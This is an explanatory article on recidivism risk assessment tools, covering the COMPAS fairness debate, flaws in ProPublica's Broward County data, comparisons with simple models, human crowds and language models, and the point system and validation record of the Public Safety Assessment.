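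Northpointe's William Dieterich, Christina Mendoza and Tim Brennan replied later that year in *COMPAS Risk Scales*. They reported an AUC for general recidivism of 0.70 overall, 0.69 for Black defendants and 0.69 for white defendants. The overall figure can be higher than both because it also compares people across the two groups. They also complained that ProPublica had not reported overall accuracy by race, which at ProPublica's cut-off is 64 percent for Black defendants and 67 percent for white defendants.

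Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, preferred to measure how often a medium or high score was wrong. By ProPublica's counts, 37 percent of Black defendants with a medium or high general score had no new arrest, compared with 41 percent of white defendants with such scores. For the violent score, the shares were 79 and 83 percent. By this measure, a medium or high score was slightly more reliable for Black defendants.

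Low scores were slightly less reliable for Black defendants. Among people with a low general score, 35 percent of Black defendants and 29 percent of white defendants had a new arrest, and for violence the rates were 9 and 7 percent. Some of the difference may arise because each label covers several deciles. White defendants' scores clustered at the bottom of the scale while Black defendants' scores were spread evenly, so white defendants labeled low tended to be in lower deciles than Black defendants with the same label.

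### Why the two measures conflict

Northpointe and ProPublica could each support their case from the same table because they used different denominators. Northpointe divided the mistakes by the number of people with a given label, and ProPublica divided them by the number with a given outcome.

Suppose 500 of the 1,000 defendants in one group reoffend, and 400 of the 1,000 in another. In each group, a tool flags 60 percent of the reoffenders, and 60 percent of the people it flags reoffend.

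- In the first group, 500 people reoffend and the tool flags 300 of them. It must also flag 200 of the 500 non-reoffenders, a false positive rate of 40 percent.
- In the second group, 400 people reoffend and the tool flags 240 of them. It must also flag 160 of the 600 non-reoffenders, a false positive rate of 27 percent.

Flagged people are equally likely to reoffend in both groups, but people who will not reoffend are more likely to be flagged in the first group. If the tool instead flagged 60 percent of reoffenders and 30 percent of non-reoffenders in both groups, 67 percent of flagged people would reoffend in the first group and 57 percent in the second.

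The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova expressed the relationship as a formula in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2016). Let *p* be the base rate, PPV (positive predictive value) the share of flagged people who reoffend, FPR the false positive rate and FNR the false negative rate. In a group of *N* people, the tool correctly flags *N* × *p* × (1 − FNR) and wrongly flags *N* × (1 − *p*) × FPR. The ratio of wrong flags to correct ones must also equal (1 − PPV) / PPV. Solving for the false positive rate gives:

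FPR = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same positive predictive value and the same false negative rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. Among tools that flag any reoffenders, the only exception is one that never flags anyone wrongly, which no recidivism tool achieves.

The formula also shows that most of the Broward gap in false positive rates would have remained if COMPAS had had a PPV of 61 percent and a false negative rate of 37 percent for both races. With the base rates in ProPublica's sample, the false positive rate would have been 43 percent for Black defendants and 26 percent for white defendants, compared with the 45 and 23 percent that ProPublica found.

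Northpointe's measure helps a judge interpret a defendant's score. ProPublica's measure shows how often people who would not reoffend are wrongly labelled high risk. A county could equalise these false positive rates across races by setting a higher cut-off for Black defendants, but the same label would then correspond to different risks for defendants of different races.

Neither measure shows why the base rates differ or whether COMPAS itself depends on race. ProPublica's regression could not settle the second question either. The arithmetic also uses arrests to stand for reoffending. If the police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, policing accounts for part of the difference in base rates. A score could then predict arrests equally well for both groups and still overstate how often Black defendants offend.

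### The two-year sampling error

ProPublica published its data, and researchers adopted the files as a standard test for new prediction methods. Three years later, the economist Matias Barenstein became the first to report a serious mistake in how ProPublica had built the two-year samples. He found it by plotting the dates when the county screened people (*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, 2019).

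The criminal records ended on 1 April 2016, so nobody screened after 1 April 2014 could be followed for two years. ProPublica removed those people from the general file if they had no new arrest but kept the 998 who had one. The table compares the published file with Barenstein's correction, which drops those 998 people. The last row shows the accuracy of predicting that nobody will have a new arrest.

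| | Published file | Corrected file |
|---|---|---|
| People | 7,214 | 6,216 |
| Base rate | 45.1% | 36.2% |
| Flagged people who reoffended | 61% | 52% |
| Low scorers who did not reoffend | 69% | 76% |
| False positive rate | 32.3% | 32.3% |
| False negative rate | 37.4% | 37.3% |
| Accuracy of COMPAS | 65.4% | 65.8% |
| Accuracy of predicting no arrests | 54.9% | 63.8% |

The false positive rate is the same because the error did not affect non-reoffenders. The false negative rate hardly changes because the extra reoffenders had scores much like those of the others. The AUC therefore hardly changes either, and the racial gap in error rates remains. But ProPublica's 61 percent should have been 52 percent, and the 20 percent for the violent sample is probably too high as well, because that sample has the same flaw. Northpointe used the same data for its reply and did not notice the problem.

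Comparisons of models by AUC are fairly safe from this error, provided that no model uses the screening date as an input. A model that did could learn that everyone in the data screened after 1 April 2014 reoffended, and it would then score well for a reason unrelated to risk.

The errors in the published file affect comparisons of accuracy more. COMPAS is ten percentage points more accurate than predicting that no one will be arrested in the published file, but only two points more accurate in the corrected one. A different cut-off might do better, but 65 percent accuracy is much less impressive when predicting no arrests achieves 64. A model trained on the published file will also overestimate the average person's probability of arrest by about a quarter.

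### Other faults in the files

Barenstein also found that ProPublica calculated people's ages as of April 2016, when it collected the data, one to three years after the county screened them. COMPAS used their ages at screening. A rival model trained on the published ages is at a small disadvantage because it has slightly wrong values for one of the strongest predictors.

The violent file has a larger fault. It leaves out everyone whose new arrest was for a non-violent offence, when it should have counted them as people without a violent arrest. Cleaning reduces the file from 4,743 people to 4,020, of whom 652 are violent reoffenders. That is a base rate of 16 percent, compared with 11 percent in ProPublica's main violent sample. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021) lists the file as one of the two most widely used subsets, along with a 7,214-person file for general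 recidivism.

This omission probably makes every model look better at predicting violence, because a model tested on the reduced file has to distinguish violent reoffenders only from people with no new arrest. In practice it would also have to distinguish them from people who go on to commit theft or sell drugs, many of whom have similar ages and records.

Some errors are closer to random noise. ProPublica checked 400 cases and found that 3.75 percent matched a person to the wrong criminal record. Its local records may also miss arrests in other states. Such errors tend to lower the measured accuracy of all models, and they make small differences between models harder to detect. ProPublica also dropped the last 756 people in its numbered list for no reason that Barenstein could identify.

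Rudin and colleagues rebuilt their files from ProPublica's underlying database, which may have avoided the two-year error. Two papers based on "the COMPAS data" can therefore differ in the people they include, the ages they use and their base rates.

### Objections that cleaner files would not answer

Even without errors, the Broward County files would record arrests rather than offences. Bao, Zhou and colleagues (2021) argue in *It's COMPASlicated* that this and other features make the data a poor benchmark for fairness methods. The problems they identify affect comparisons between models in different ways.

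Measuring recidivism by arrests favours models trained in the same county, because they can learn local policing patterns as well as local crime. Northpointe developed COMPAS on other populations. A local model that outperforms COMPAS therefore predicts Broward arrests better, but it may not predict offending better. Counts of prior arrests, used as inputs, also reflect policing patterns. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) likewise warns that an algorithm's true accuracy may differ significantly from its accuracy on biased data.

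The sheriff's office recorded Hispanic as a race, so the files do not show which people are both Black and Hispanic. Labeling errors of this kind can change the apparent gap between groups in fairness comparisons, but they do not affect a model's overall AUC unless race is one of its inputs.

The length of follow-up matters more for a comparison with the PSA because, as Bao and colleagues point out, the two years include arrests after a defendant's case had closed. That suits the general COMPAS scale, which predicts over two years, but not a pretrial tool like the PSA.

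They also list a restricted range of risk scores among the problems. If judges detain many of the riskiest defendants, the people left to follow up are more alike than defendants in general, and so harder for any model to rank by risk. The AUCs from Broward County may then understate how well a tool would rank all defendants. This selection can also distort comparisons between tools, because a model trained on released people has learned little about the people judges usually detain.

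Bao and colleagues conclude that researchers should not use the data for a typical "horse-race" between fairness algorithms. Some researchers accept the criticism but still use the data. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) proposes an improvement on a method that others had demonstrated with COMPAS, and includes results on the same data only as a technical comparison. This use is reasonable because it makes no claim about criminal justice.

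The objection is also weaker when COMPAS itself is the subject. A researcher needs data from Broward County to test whether a short rule predicts rearrest there as well as COMPAS did. The answer still applies only to that county, to those years and to arrests.

*Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) reports that individual models trained on the COMPAS data had "radically different group-specific error rates". A researcher who trains each model only a few times may therefore report a difference between models that another random split of the same data would reverse. Averaging many models reduced the gap between groups' false positive rates to 1.8–3 percentage points, with accuracy as good as the best published results. Chouldechova's formula still applies to the averaged model, so if the base rates differ, its predictive values or false negative rates must differ too.

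## Short rules, lay people and newer models tested against COMPAS

In 2017 and 2018, two teams tested how little information it takes to predict reoffending in Broward County as accurately as COMPAS. One team wrote a program that finds the best short list of rules, and the other paid people with no legal training to guess who would reoffend. Both used ProPublica's published data, which overrepresents reoffenders, and both came within two percentage points of the accuracy of COMPAS's general score.

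### Guesses from online workers

Julia Dressel and Hany Farid reported their experiment in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (2018), the *Science Advances* article that drew Equivant's "six inputs" reply. They chose 1,000 of the 7,214 defendants at random and recruited 400 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. Each participant read descriptions of 50 defendants and predicted whether each would commit another crime within two years. The descriptions gave the defendant's age, sex, current charge, whether it was a felony or a misdemeanour, and earlier adult and juvenile offences. After each answer, participants learned whether they had been right. According to a news report preserved in the AI Incident Database, they earned a dollar, plus another five if their accuracy was over 65 percent.

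Individual participants were right 62 percent of the time on average. Bansak reanalysed the data in *Can nonexperts really emulate statistical learning methods?* (2018) and found that individual scores ranged from 38 to 80 percent, with a median of 64. Because 20 people had judged each defendant, Dressel and Farid could also take a majority vote. The vote was right for 67 percent of defendants and COMPAS for 65.2 percent, according to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018). The news report mistakenly gave the vote's 67 percent as the median worker's score, which was actually slightly lower than that of COMPAS.

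The vote's lead over COMPAS could easily be due to chance. The two agreed on 69.2 percent of defendants and disagreed on the other 308. Because each prediction was yes or no, exactly one of them was right in each disagreement, and the two accuracy figures imply that the vote was right about 163 times and COMPAS about 145. If both had been equally likely to be right in each of these cases, a gap at least this large would appear about a third of the time. The data are compatible with a true difference anywhere between a lead of about 1.6 percentage points for COMPAS and a lead of about 5 points for the vote.

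Dressel and Farid also trained simple models on the same file. A logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of facts into a probability, was 66.6 percent accurate with seven facts about each defendant, compared with 65.4 percent for COMPAS, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?* (2019). They then cut the inputs to two:

probability of reoffending = 1 / (1 + e^−*z*), where *z* = *a* − *b* × age + *c* × prior convictions

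The computer chooses *a*, *b* and *c* to fit the training data. This model performed almost identically to COMPAS in accuracy and bias, and it is the source of the often-repeated claim that two variables predict as well as COMPAS.

### The best short rule list

A rule list is even simpler than a regression because it needs no arithmetic. It is a series of if-then statements. Each person gets the prediction from the first statement that fits, and anyone who fits none gets a default. Most programs build these lists greedily, adding whichever rule looks best at each step, so they can miss a better combination. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2017) introduced CORELS, a program that keeps searching until it has proved that no better list exists.

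"Better" means a lower value of this objective:

*R* = share of people misclassified + λ × number of rules

The constant λ is the penalty for each rule added to the list. Angelino and colleagues used 0.005 for the Broward data, so an extra rule is worth adding only if it reduces the error rate by more than half a percentage point. In their training sets of about 6,217 people, that means more than 31 fewer people misclassified.

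They started from 6,907 complete records and turned facts such as age, sex and number of priors into about 122 conditions, each with one or two parts ("aged 18 to 20 and male"). Those conditions can be combined into about 25 billion lists of up to five rules. Checking every list of up to ten rules would take a laptop 21 million years.

CORELS avoids most of this work because rules added at the end of a list cannot undo mistakes made at the beginning. Suppose the best complete list so far has three rules and misclassifies 33 percent of people, so its *R* is 0.33 + 0.015 = 0.345. The program then tries a two-rule beginning that already misclassifies 34 percent. Every list that starts this way will have an *R* of at least 0.34 + 0.01 = 0.35, so the program can discard them all without evaluating them. Computer scientists call this method branch and bound.

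Several other bounds eliminate more lists:

- A rule that applies to fewer than 31 people cannot correct enough errors to pay for itself.
- If two beginnings contain the same rules in a different order, they leave the same people unclassified, so the program keeps only the more accurate order.
- Some people have identical recorded features but different outcomes. Any list must give them all the same prediction, so it will be wrong about at least the smaller group.

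The bound on identical people mattered most in Broward County. Without it, the program ran for more than two hours and ran out of memory before finishing the proof. With all the bounds, it examined 28 million beginnings in about 36 seconds.

CORELS produced this list, or an equivalent one, for seven of the ten training sets:

1. If the defendant is male and aged 18 to 20, predict reoffending.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is 21 or 22 and has two or three priors, predict reoffending.
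3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three priors, predict reoffending.
4. Otherwise, predict no reoffending.

For the other three training sets, it added a rule that treats people aged 23 to 25 with two or three priors the same as those aged 21 or 22.

Rule 1 does not apply to a 22-year-old man with two priors, because he is over 20, but rule 2 does, and it predicts that he will reoffend. If he were 23 with the same record, none of the first three rules would apply, and the prediction would be that he will not reoffend. Some of these jumps are hard to defend. A woman with three priors gets a prediction of reoffending if she is 21 or 22, but not if she is 20 or 23. Under the published COMPAS formula, by contrast, getting older can only lower the violent score.

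Across the ten test sets, the lists were 66.5 percent accurate on average and COMPAS was 66.0 percent accurate. In a test set of about 690 people, that is a difference of three or four people. The accuracy of both varied much more than this between test sets, with a standard deviation of nearly two percentage points.

Angelino and colleagues then restricted the program to age and priors. It found the same list for all ten training sets, which predicts reoffending for anyone with more than three priors and for anyone under 25 with two or three. Its accuracy was again comparable to that of COMPAS. The list also avoids the odd treatment of women aged 20 and 21.

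The proof of optimality covers only rule lists built from those 122 conditions, at that value of λ, on the training data. A different kind of model could predict better, so Angelino and colleagues also tested eight other learning methods, including random forests, which average many decision trees. They found no statistically significant differences in accuracy on the test sets.

The short lists did not remove the racial gap in error rates either. Black defendants had much higher false positive rates than white defendants, as they did under COMPAS. None of the best lists used race, even when the researchers offered the program conditions that included it. The lists are short enough for anyone to see that the gap must come from age, sex and priors. Black defendants were younger on average and had longer records, with 4.4 earlier crimes compared with 2.6 for white defendants.

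### Conditions in which people fall behind

Dressel and Farid wrote that their results "cast significant doubt on the entire effort of algorithmic recidivism prediction". Bansak objected that they had mostly compared yes-or-no answers, whereas courts often use estimated probabilities. He used the share of the 20 participants who had answered yes as the crowd's probability estimate. These estimates were overconfident, with too many near 0 and 100 percent, and a logistic regression and a boosted-tree model were both better calibrated.

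The yes-or-no question probably caused some of that overconfidence. If all 20 participants think a defendant has a 60 percent chance of reoffending, all 20 will answer yes, and the crowd's estimate becomes 100 percent. Bansak's comparison shows that models trained on the Broward data produce better probabilities than the share of participants who answered yes, but it did not include COMPAS, so it does not show whether COMPAS does too.

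*The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) reports new experiments that tested whether Dressel and Farid had made the task unusually easy. Dressel and Farid's participants saw a few facts about each defendant, most of them strongly related to reoffending. They received feedback after every answer, and because nearly half of the defendants had reoffended, participants did not need to adjust for a rare outcome. Judges usually have much messier files and may never find out what happened to the people they sentenced or released.

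Lin and colleagues collected 32,250 judgments from 645 Mechanical Turk participants. They asked for a probability on a 30-point scale, told everyone the base rate and gave feedback to a randomly chosen group. They used the same 1,000 Broward defendants for two experiments, one on any new arrest and one on violent arrests. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions. The regression uses the same facts the participants saw, and the figures for participants who got feedback cover only their last ten answers, to allow time for learning.

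| | People with feedback | People without feedback | COMPAS | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any new arrest (base rate 48%) | 64 | 62 | 65 | 68 |
| Violent arrest (base rate 11%) | 83 | 60 | 89 | 89 |

For any new arrest, the result was close to Dressel and Farid's. People did much worse at predicting violent arrests, especially without feedback, when they were wrong about 40 of every 100 defendants. At most 11 of those 40 could be violent reoffenders they missed, so they wrongly predicted violence for at least 29, even though they knew the base rate. Feedback taught them to predict violence less often.

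COMPAS's 89 percent accuracy is no better than predicting no violent arrests at all. The figure is higher than in ProPublica's tables, most likely because Lin and colleagues used a stricter cut-off and counted a prediction as "yes" only if the probability was above 50 percent. The experiment on violence therefore shows that people overestimate rare risks, but not that COMPAS is good at identifying the few defendants who will be violent.

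Ranking is a better test when the outcome is rare. Lin and colleagues compared rankings using two other groups of offenders, who had been assessed with the Level of Service Inventory–Revised (LSI-R). These records allowed them to vary how much information participants saw. Some saw only age, sex and number of past arrests, while others saw age, sex and a sentence on each of ten risk factors, such as drinking, employment and friends.

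With the short descriptions, people without feedback ranked offenders about as well as a regression that used the same facts. The longer descriptions hardly helped people, but they improved the regression's ranking. The table shows, for the longer descriptions, the percentage of all reoffenders ranked in the riskier half of the group. A random ranking would put 50 percent there.

| | People | LSI-R | Regression |
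|---|---|---|---|
| 1,954 people on probation, 9% sent back to prison or jail | 58 | 74 | 80 |
| 311 people under supervision, 29% rearrested | 57 | 62 | 66 |

The larger group provides the stronger evidence. In the smaller one, only about 90 people reoffended, so the LSI-R's lead of five percentage points amounts to four or five people.

Algorithms therefore outperformed people when the outcome was rare, when people got no feedback and when there were more than a few useful facts to combine. Real decisions often have all three features. However, the participants were not judges, and the researchers had removed irrelevant details from the longer descriptions. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, describes the laboratory evidence as mixed, with people sometimes matching algorithms and sometimes doing worse.

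The reply's results support algorithms in general much more strongly than they support COMPAS. The researchers' own regression used only a few facts, yet it was three percentage points more accurate than COMPAS on the original question of predicting any new arrest.

### Does COMPAS add anything to age and priors?

Two predictors can be equally accurate and still contain different information, so these studies do not show that COMPAS adds nothing to what a court could learn from a defendant's age and record. Many readers have concluded that it adds nothing, and Angelino and colleagues come close to this view. They write that it is "not clear what value COMPAS scores possess" and that the survey data have not made COMPAS more accurate than transparent models. A smaller problem is that the contrast between the survey and these models is partly exaggerated, because the general score uses only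 some of the 137 questions.

COMPAS and the majority vote were often wrong about different people. Both were right about 507 defendants, both were wrong about 185, and they disagreed about 308. Someone who always knew which of the two to trust would have been right 81.5 percent of the time, though nobody can know that in advance. Comparing COMPAS with the two-variable model cannot show whether COMPAS adds anything to age and priors. To test that, a researcher could fit one model with age and priors and another that also includes the COMPAS score, then compare them on new defendants.

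The comparisons also slightly favour the short rules. Their developers trained them on local defendants and chose them for accuracy at a single cut-off, whereas nobody set the boundary between low and medium COMPAS scores to maximise accuracy in Broward County.

#### One cut-off or a full ranking

Equivant replied to Dressel and Farid that COMPAS meets the 0.70 standard for AUC, according to the news report in the AI Incident Database. Accuracy at one cut-off ignores much of the information in a ten-point score. Judging by ProPublica's error rates, COMPAS would have an AUC of about 0.65 if it gave only two results, low or not low. Northpointe measured an AUC of 0.70 with all ten deciles.

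A serious weakness of the CORELS list is that it treats a man of 19 with no record the same as a man of 40 with ten priors. An agency that can supervise only the riskiest tenth of defendants could not use the list to pick them. The two-variable regression avoids this problem because it gives each defendant a probability.

COMPAS has no clear lead in ranking defendants either, and the available evidence suggests that a short regression ranks those in Broward at least as well. Bansak reports an AUC of 0.709 when the share of yes answers in the majority-vote data is used as a score, and found some evidence that regression and boosted trees did better. The people and the models all used only the seven facts in the file.

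#### The treatment scales

The needs scales also make COMPAS useful for rehabilitation and treatment, as *Understanding risk with FOTRES?* notes. A rule based on age and priors does not serve this purpose, because it gives a probation officer no information about whether someone needs a drug programme.

None of these studies tested the treatment scales, so the results are not evidence against them. But the scales are a weak reason to use the COMPAS risk score, because an agency could estimate risk from a published formula and interview people about their needs separately. The agency would then have to justify the long interview by showing that it leads to better treatment.

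#### A possible ceiling

COMPAS, the majority vote, the rule list and the regressions were all between 65 and 68 percent accurate at predicting any new arrest. Such different methods would be unlikely to be similarly accurate unless something in the data limited them all. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) quotes a finding that prediction problems almost always have several models with equivalent accuracy, which researchers call model multiplicity.

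CORELS's most useful bound shows one way accuracy can be limited. If 100 men aged 22 all have two priors and the same current charge, and 55 of them reoffend, no model that uses only their age, sex, priors and charge can be right about more than 55 of them. More data on the same facts, or a more powerful algorithm, would not help.

COMPAS had extra information from interviews and did no better, so the few facts in ProPublica's file may not be the only limit on accuracy. Whether police arrest someone over the next two years depends partly on events that have not happened yet and on where officers patrol. Alternatively, the interview answers may be useful, but COMPAS may use them poorly in Broward County. These results don't show which explanation is correct.

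More information can improve how well a model ranks people by risk even when it barely changes the model's accuracy. In the LSI-R experiments, the longer descriptions hardly changed the regression's accuracy, because almost nobody's estimated risk was above 50 percent and the best yes-or-no answer was nearly always no. The regression's ranking still improved. A study that reports only accuracy could miss the value of additional questions.

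### Language models on the same defendants

*Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models* (Mallari, Adebayo and colleagues, 2024) tested the language models GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 90B and Mistral NeMo on Dressel and Farid's 1,000 descriptions. The models were given the same yes-or-no question as the human participants, and each test was run three times.

None of the three was more accurate than the human majority vote or COMPAS. On average they were less than two percentage points behind COMPAS, and the best almost equaled it only when the description included the defendant's race. All three predicted reoffending for more people than actually reoffended, and they overestimated most for Hispanic defendants. Their answers matched the human vote for 83 to 87 percent of defendants but matched COMPAS for only 60 to 67 percent.

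The overestimates resemble those made by Lin and colleagues' participants who received no feedback. The basic prompt included neither the base rate nor any solved examples, whereas Dressel and Farid's participants had up to 49 earlier cases to learn from. Mallari and colleagues acknowledge that prompts designed for language models might produce better results.

They also told the models what COMPAS or the human participants had predicted. Accuracy rose for every model and racial group, and the COMPAS scores helped more than the human votes. This is weak evidence that COMPAS contains information that the short descriptions lack. The scores also made the models predict reoffending less often, so some of the gain may have come from correcting their overestimates. A sentence about the base rate might have done that equally well.

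Other changes to the prompt altered the models' predictions in ways that would be alarming in a court. The researchers added a photograph to each description, showing a different person from the defendant's demographic group. The models then generally predicted less reoffending and were more accurate. A placeholder image without a face had very similar effects, so the models were reacting more to the presence of an image than to its content. When the researchers told the models to ignore protected characteristics such as race, Llama predicted far fewer reoffenders and became less accurate in almost every test.

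Language models have improved greatly since 2024, so these results are a poor guide to how current ones would behave. Newer models may well be better calibrated and less easily swayed by an irrelevant picture. But if they receive only the same seven facts, they still have little room to outperform a regression, because they cannot distinguish between defendants with identical descriptions.

Newer research still uses the simple models. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), which studies ways to combine human and machine judgments, used 1,000 cases and 20,000 human predictions from Dressel and Farid. For the machine judgments, it used a logistic regression with only age and the number of earlier non-juvenile crimes as inputs, because models with few inputs had already performed well on these data.

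A language model would be more likely to outperform the simple rules if it had more information about each person. *AgenticSimLaw* (2026) uses richer data, from a national survey of people born between 1980 and 1984. It has language models debate each case in a simulated courtroom before predicting whether the person will be rearrested within three years. Its results are not directly comparable with the accuracy of COMPAS in Broward County, because the people, the information about them and the follow-up period all differ.

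## The Public Safety Assessment: its nine factors and its record in use

The PSA is nearly as simple as the short rules that matched COMPAS in Broward County. It adds up points for a defendant's age, current charge and court record, and anyone who has the record can check the sum. It estimates the risk of three outcomes between an arrest and the end of the case: failure to appear (FTA) at a hearing, a new criminal arrest (NCA) and a new violent criminal arrest (NVCA).

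### Nine factors and three totals

The table gives the points from the formula in *Public Safety Assessment* (2016), published by the Laura and John Arnold Foundation, which funded the tool. It has eleven rows for nine factors because the tool also counts two combinations, a violent charge at age 20 or younger and any prior conviction for a misdemeanor or felony.

| Factor | FTA | NCA | NVCA |
|---|---|---|---|
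| Aged 22 or younger at arrest | – | 2 | – |
| Current violent offence | – | – | 2 |
| Current violent offence and aged 20 or younger | – | – | 1 |
| Pending charge at the time of the offence | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Prior misdemeanour conviction | – | 1 | – |
| Prior felony conviction | – | 1 | – |
| Prior conviction of either kind | 1 | – | 1 |
| Prior violent convictions | – | 1 for one or two, 2 for more | 1 for one or two, 2 for more |
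| Missed hearings in the past two years | 2 for one, 4 for more | 1 for one, 2 for more | – |
| Missed hearing more than two years ago | 1 | – | – |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | – | 2 | – |
| Maximum | 7 | 13 | 7 |

The FTA and NCA totals then become scores from 1 to 6. *Evidence to Move Forward* (Lovins and Magnuson, 2026), a validation for Multnomah County, Oregon, gives the conversion.

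| Score | FTA points | NCA points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1–2 |
| 3 | 2 | 3–4 |
| 4 | 3–4 | 5–6 |
| 5 | 5–6 | 7–8 |
| 6 | 7 | 9–13 |

The developers merged point totals when people with those totals behaved similarly, so 3 and 4 FTA points both give a score of 4. The NVCA total determines a yes-or-no violence flag, which is "yes" at 4 points or more.

A single old conviction can count several times. One violent felony that led to a prison sentence adds 4 NCA points (one for the felony, one for the violence and two for the sentence), enough for a score of 3. Age matters much less than in COMPAS. An 18-year-old with a clean record has 2 NCA points and a score of 2, but would probably be in the middle of the COMPAS violent scale.

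The flag depends heavily on the current charge, which is not an input to the COMPAS violent score. A defendant whose current charge is not violent can reach the 4 points needed for the flag only with a pending charge and at least three violent convictions. A violent current charge is not enough by itself, since a 19-year-old with that charge, no record and no pending case has 3 points.

The foundation left out race, ethnicity and geography. The tool also excludes employment, housing, family ties, drug use and mental health, although judges usually hear about these separately, according to *About the Public Safety Assessment* from Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), which trains courts to use the PSA. None of the nine factors covers juvenile records, whereas Northpointe lists early delinquency among the main factors in its general score.

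Because the PSA leaves out personal circumstances, nobody has to interview the defendant. Multnomah County adopted it in June 2023 for that reason. The county's previous tool included three interview questions, and staff could not complete enough interviews to give judges a score for everyone. The disadvantage is that finding work and a stable home does not change a defendant's score.

### One defendant, with and without a pending charge

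Suppose police arrest a 22-year-old man on a violent charge. He has another case pending, one misdemeanour conviction and one missed hearing in the past two years.

| | FTA | NCA | NVCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Violent charge | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Pending charge | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Misdemeanour conviction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Recent missed hearing | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| Result | Score 4 | Score 5 | Flag |

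Without the pending charge, his NCA total drops to 4 and his score to 3. His NVCA total drops to 3, so the flag disappears. His FTA total drops to 3, but his score stays at 4 because totals of 3 and 4 both convert to that score. If he still had the pending charge but were a year older, his NCA score would be 4 and the flag would remain.

A pending charge is only an accusation, yet it carries more NCA points than any other factor. A court that records one by mistake, or misses one, can change the result a good deal. The defence at least has a fair chance of noticing. Under the rules in APPR's *The Public Safety Assessment* (2021), every report must show the defendant's result on each of the nine factors, so a lawyer can redo the sum. (Courts themselves may not. The same rules require software and strictly prohibit scoring by hand.)

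### Where the points came from

The foundation created the PSA in 2013. In a 2016 statement, it said the data covered 1.5 million cases from approximately 300 jurisdictions. APPR now says that development used about 750,000 cases from roughly 300 jurisdictions and a first validation used more than 500,000, for a total of about 1.25 million. The 1.5 million figure may include defendants who stayed in jail, whose cases could not be used to study missed hearings or new arrests.

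The data came from states including Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Kentucky, Maine, Ohio and Virginia, and from all 94 federal judicial districts, which made up almost a third of the jurisdictions. According to *Criminal Justice Data Used to Develop the Public Safety Assessment*, the researchers looked for data that others had already used to build or test a pretrial tool. This was practical but favoured places already interested in pretrial scoring. The sample was very large but not necessarily typical of American county jails.

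Anyone can calculate a PSA score from what the foundation has published, but its 2016 statement gives little detail on how the researchers derived the formula. According to the statement, they picked the nine factors that predicted best and set the points by how strongly each factor was related to the outcome. It does not list the factors they rejected, describe the statistical model or report an AUC. An outsider cannot retrace why two recent missed hearings add 4 FTA points and not 3.

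### From scores to release conditions

A PSA score does not come with a recommendation, so each jurisdiction writes its own release conditions matrix, a grid with FTA scores on one axis and NCA scores on the other. Judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and pretrial staff agree on a level of conditions for each cell. APPR's *High-Fidelity Implementation of the Public Safety Assessment* advises them to leave out detention, money bail and automatic increases in level ("bump-ups"). The matrix does not use the violence flag.

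Multnomah County has five levels:

| Level | Recommended condition |
|---|---|
| 0 | Release with no monitoring |
| 1 | A phone call once a month |
| 2 | A phone call every other week |
| 3 | A phone call every week |
| 3+ | A weekly phone call and possibly a monthly visit |

Staff look up the defendant's two scores in a table and recommend the monitoring level in the matching cell. Judges there use the scores only to decide how closely to monitor someone after release, not to choose between release and detention.

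Some cells of a matrix are always empty because the two scores share factors. An FTA score of 6 requires a pending charge, a conviction and at least two recent missed hearings. Those factors alone add 6 NCA points, so nobody with an FTA score of 6 can have an NCA score below 4.

Practice varies more than APPR's advice suggests. When McLean County, Illinois, adopted the PSA in 2016, the accompanying framework recommended whether to release the defendant at all. San Francisco raises the supervision level for certain charges, and Utah lets its counties modify the standard grid (Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg, 2025, *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment*). The 22-year-old in the example would have the same scores in all these places but could leave court with quite different conditions.

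### How well the scores rank defendants

*Validation of the PSA in McLean County, IL* (Greiner, Stubenberg and Halen, 2020) covers 6,345 cases from 2016 to 2020 in which the defendant spent at least a day on pretrial release. Defendants missed a hearing in 18 percent of the cases, had a new arrest in 15.5 percent and had a new violent arrest in 5.5 percent. A missed hearing counted only if the court issued a warrant. The PSA's AUC was 0.70 for failure to appear, 0.67 for new criminal activity and 0.61 for the violence flag.

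In McLean County, the number of recent missed hearings correlated more strongly with missing a hearing than the FTA score did, so the score's other three factors and the conversion to six levels seem to have added little. The researchers had no statewide arrest records, so a defendant arrested elsewhere in Illinois could count as a success.

The table compares the McLean County results with those of validations in other places. Where the last column is marked "scale", the researchers tested the graded NVCA score that the flag is based on.

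| Place | Sample | FTA | NCA | NVCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McLean County, Illinois | 6,345 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.61 (flag) |
| Fulton County, Georgia | 20,209 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.65 (scale) |
| Thurston County, Washington | 3,066 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.64 (scale) |
| Bernalillo County, New Mexico | 10,289 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.57 (flag) |
| Two other New Mexico districts | 10,872 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.58 (flag) |
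| Pennington County, South Dakota | 4,570 | 0.55 | 0.63 | not tested |
| Multnomah County, Oregon | 7,077 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.52 (flag) |

The Fulton County sample comes from RTI's *Validation and Predictive Bias Testing of the Public Safety Assessment* (2023), and the AUCs for Fulton and Thurston counties come from the summaries in APPR's *PSA Research*. The two Pennington County figures are estimates calculated from the outcome rates at each score in Zottola, Desmarais and Chen's *Local Validation of the Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County, South Dakota* (2025).

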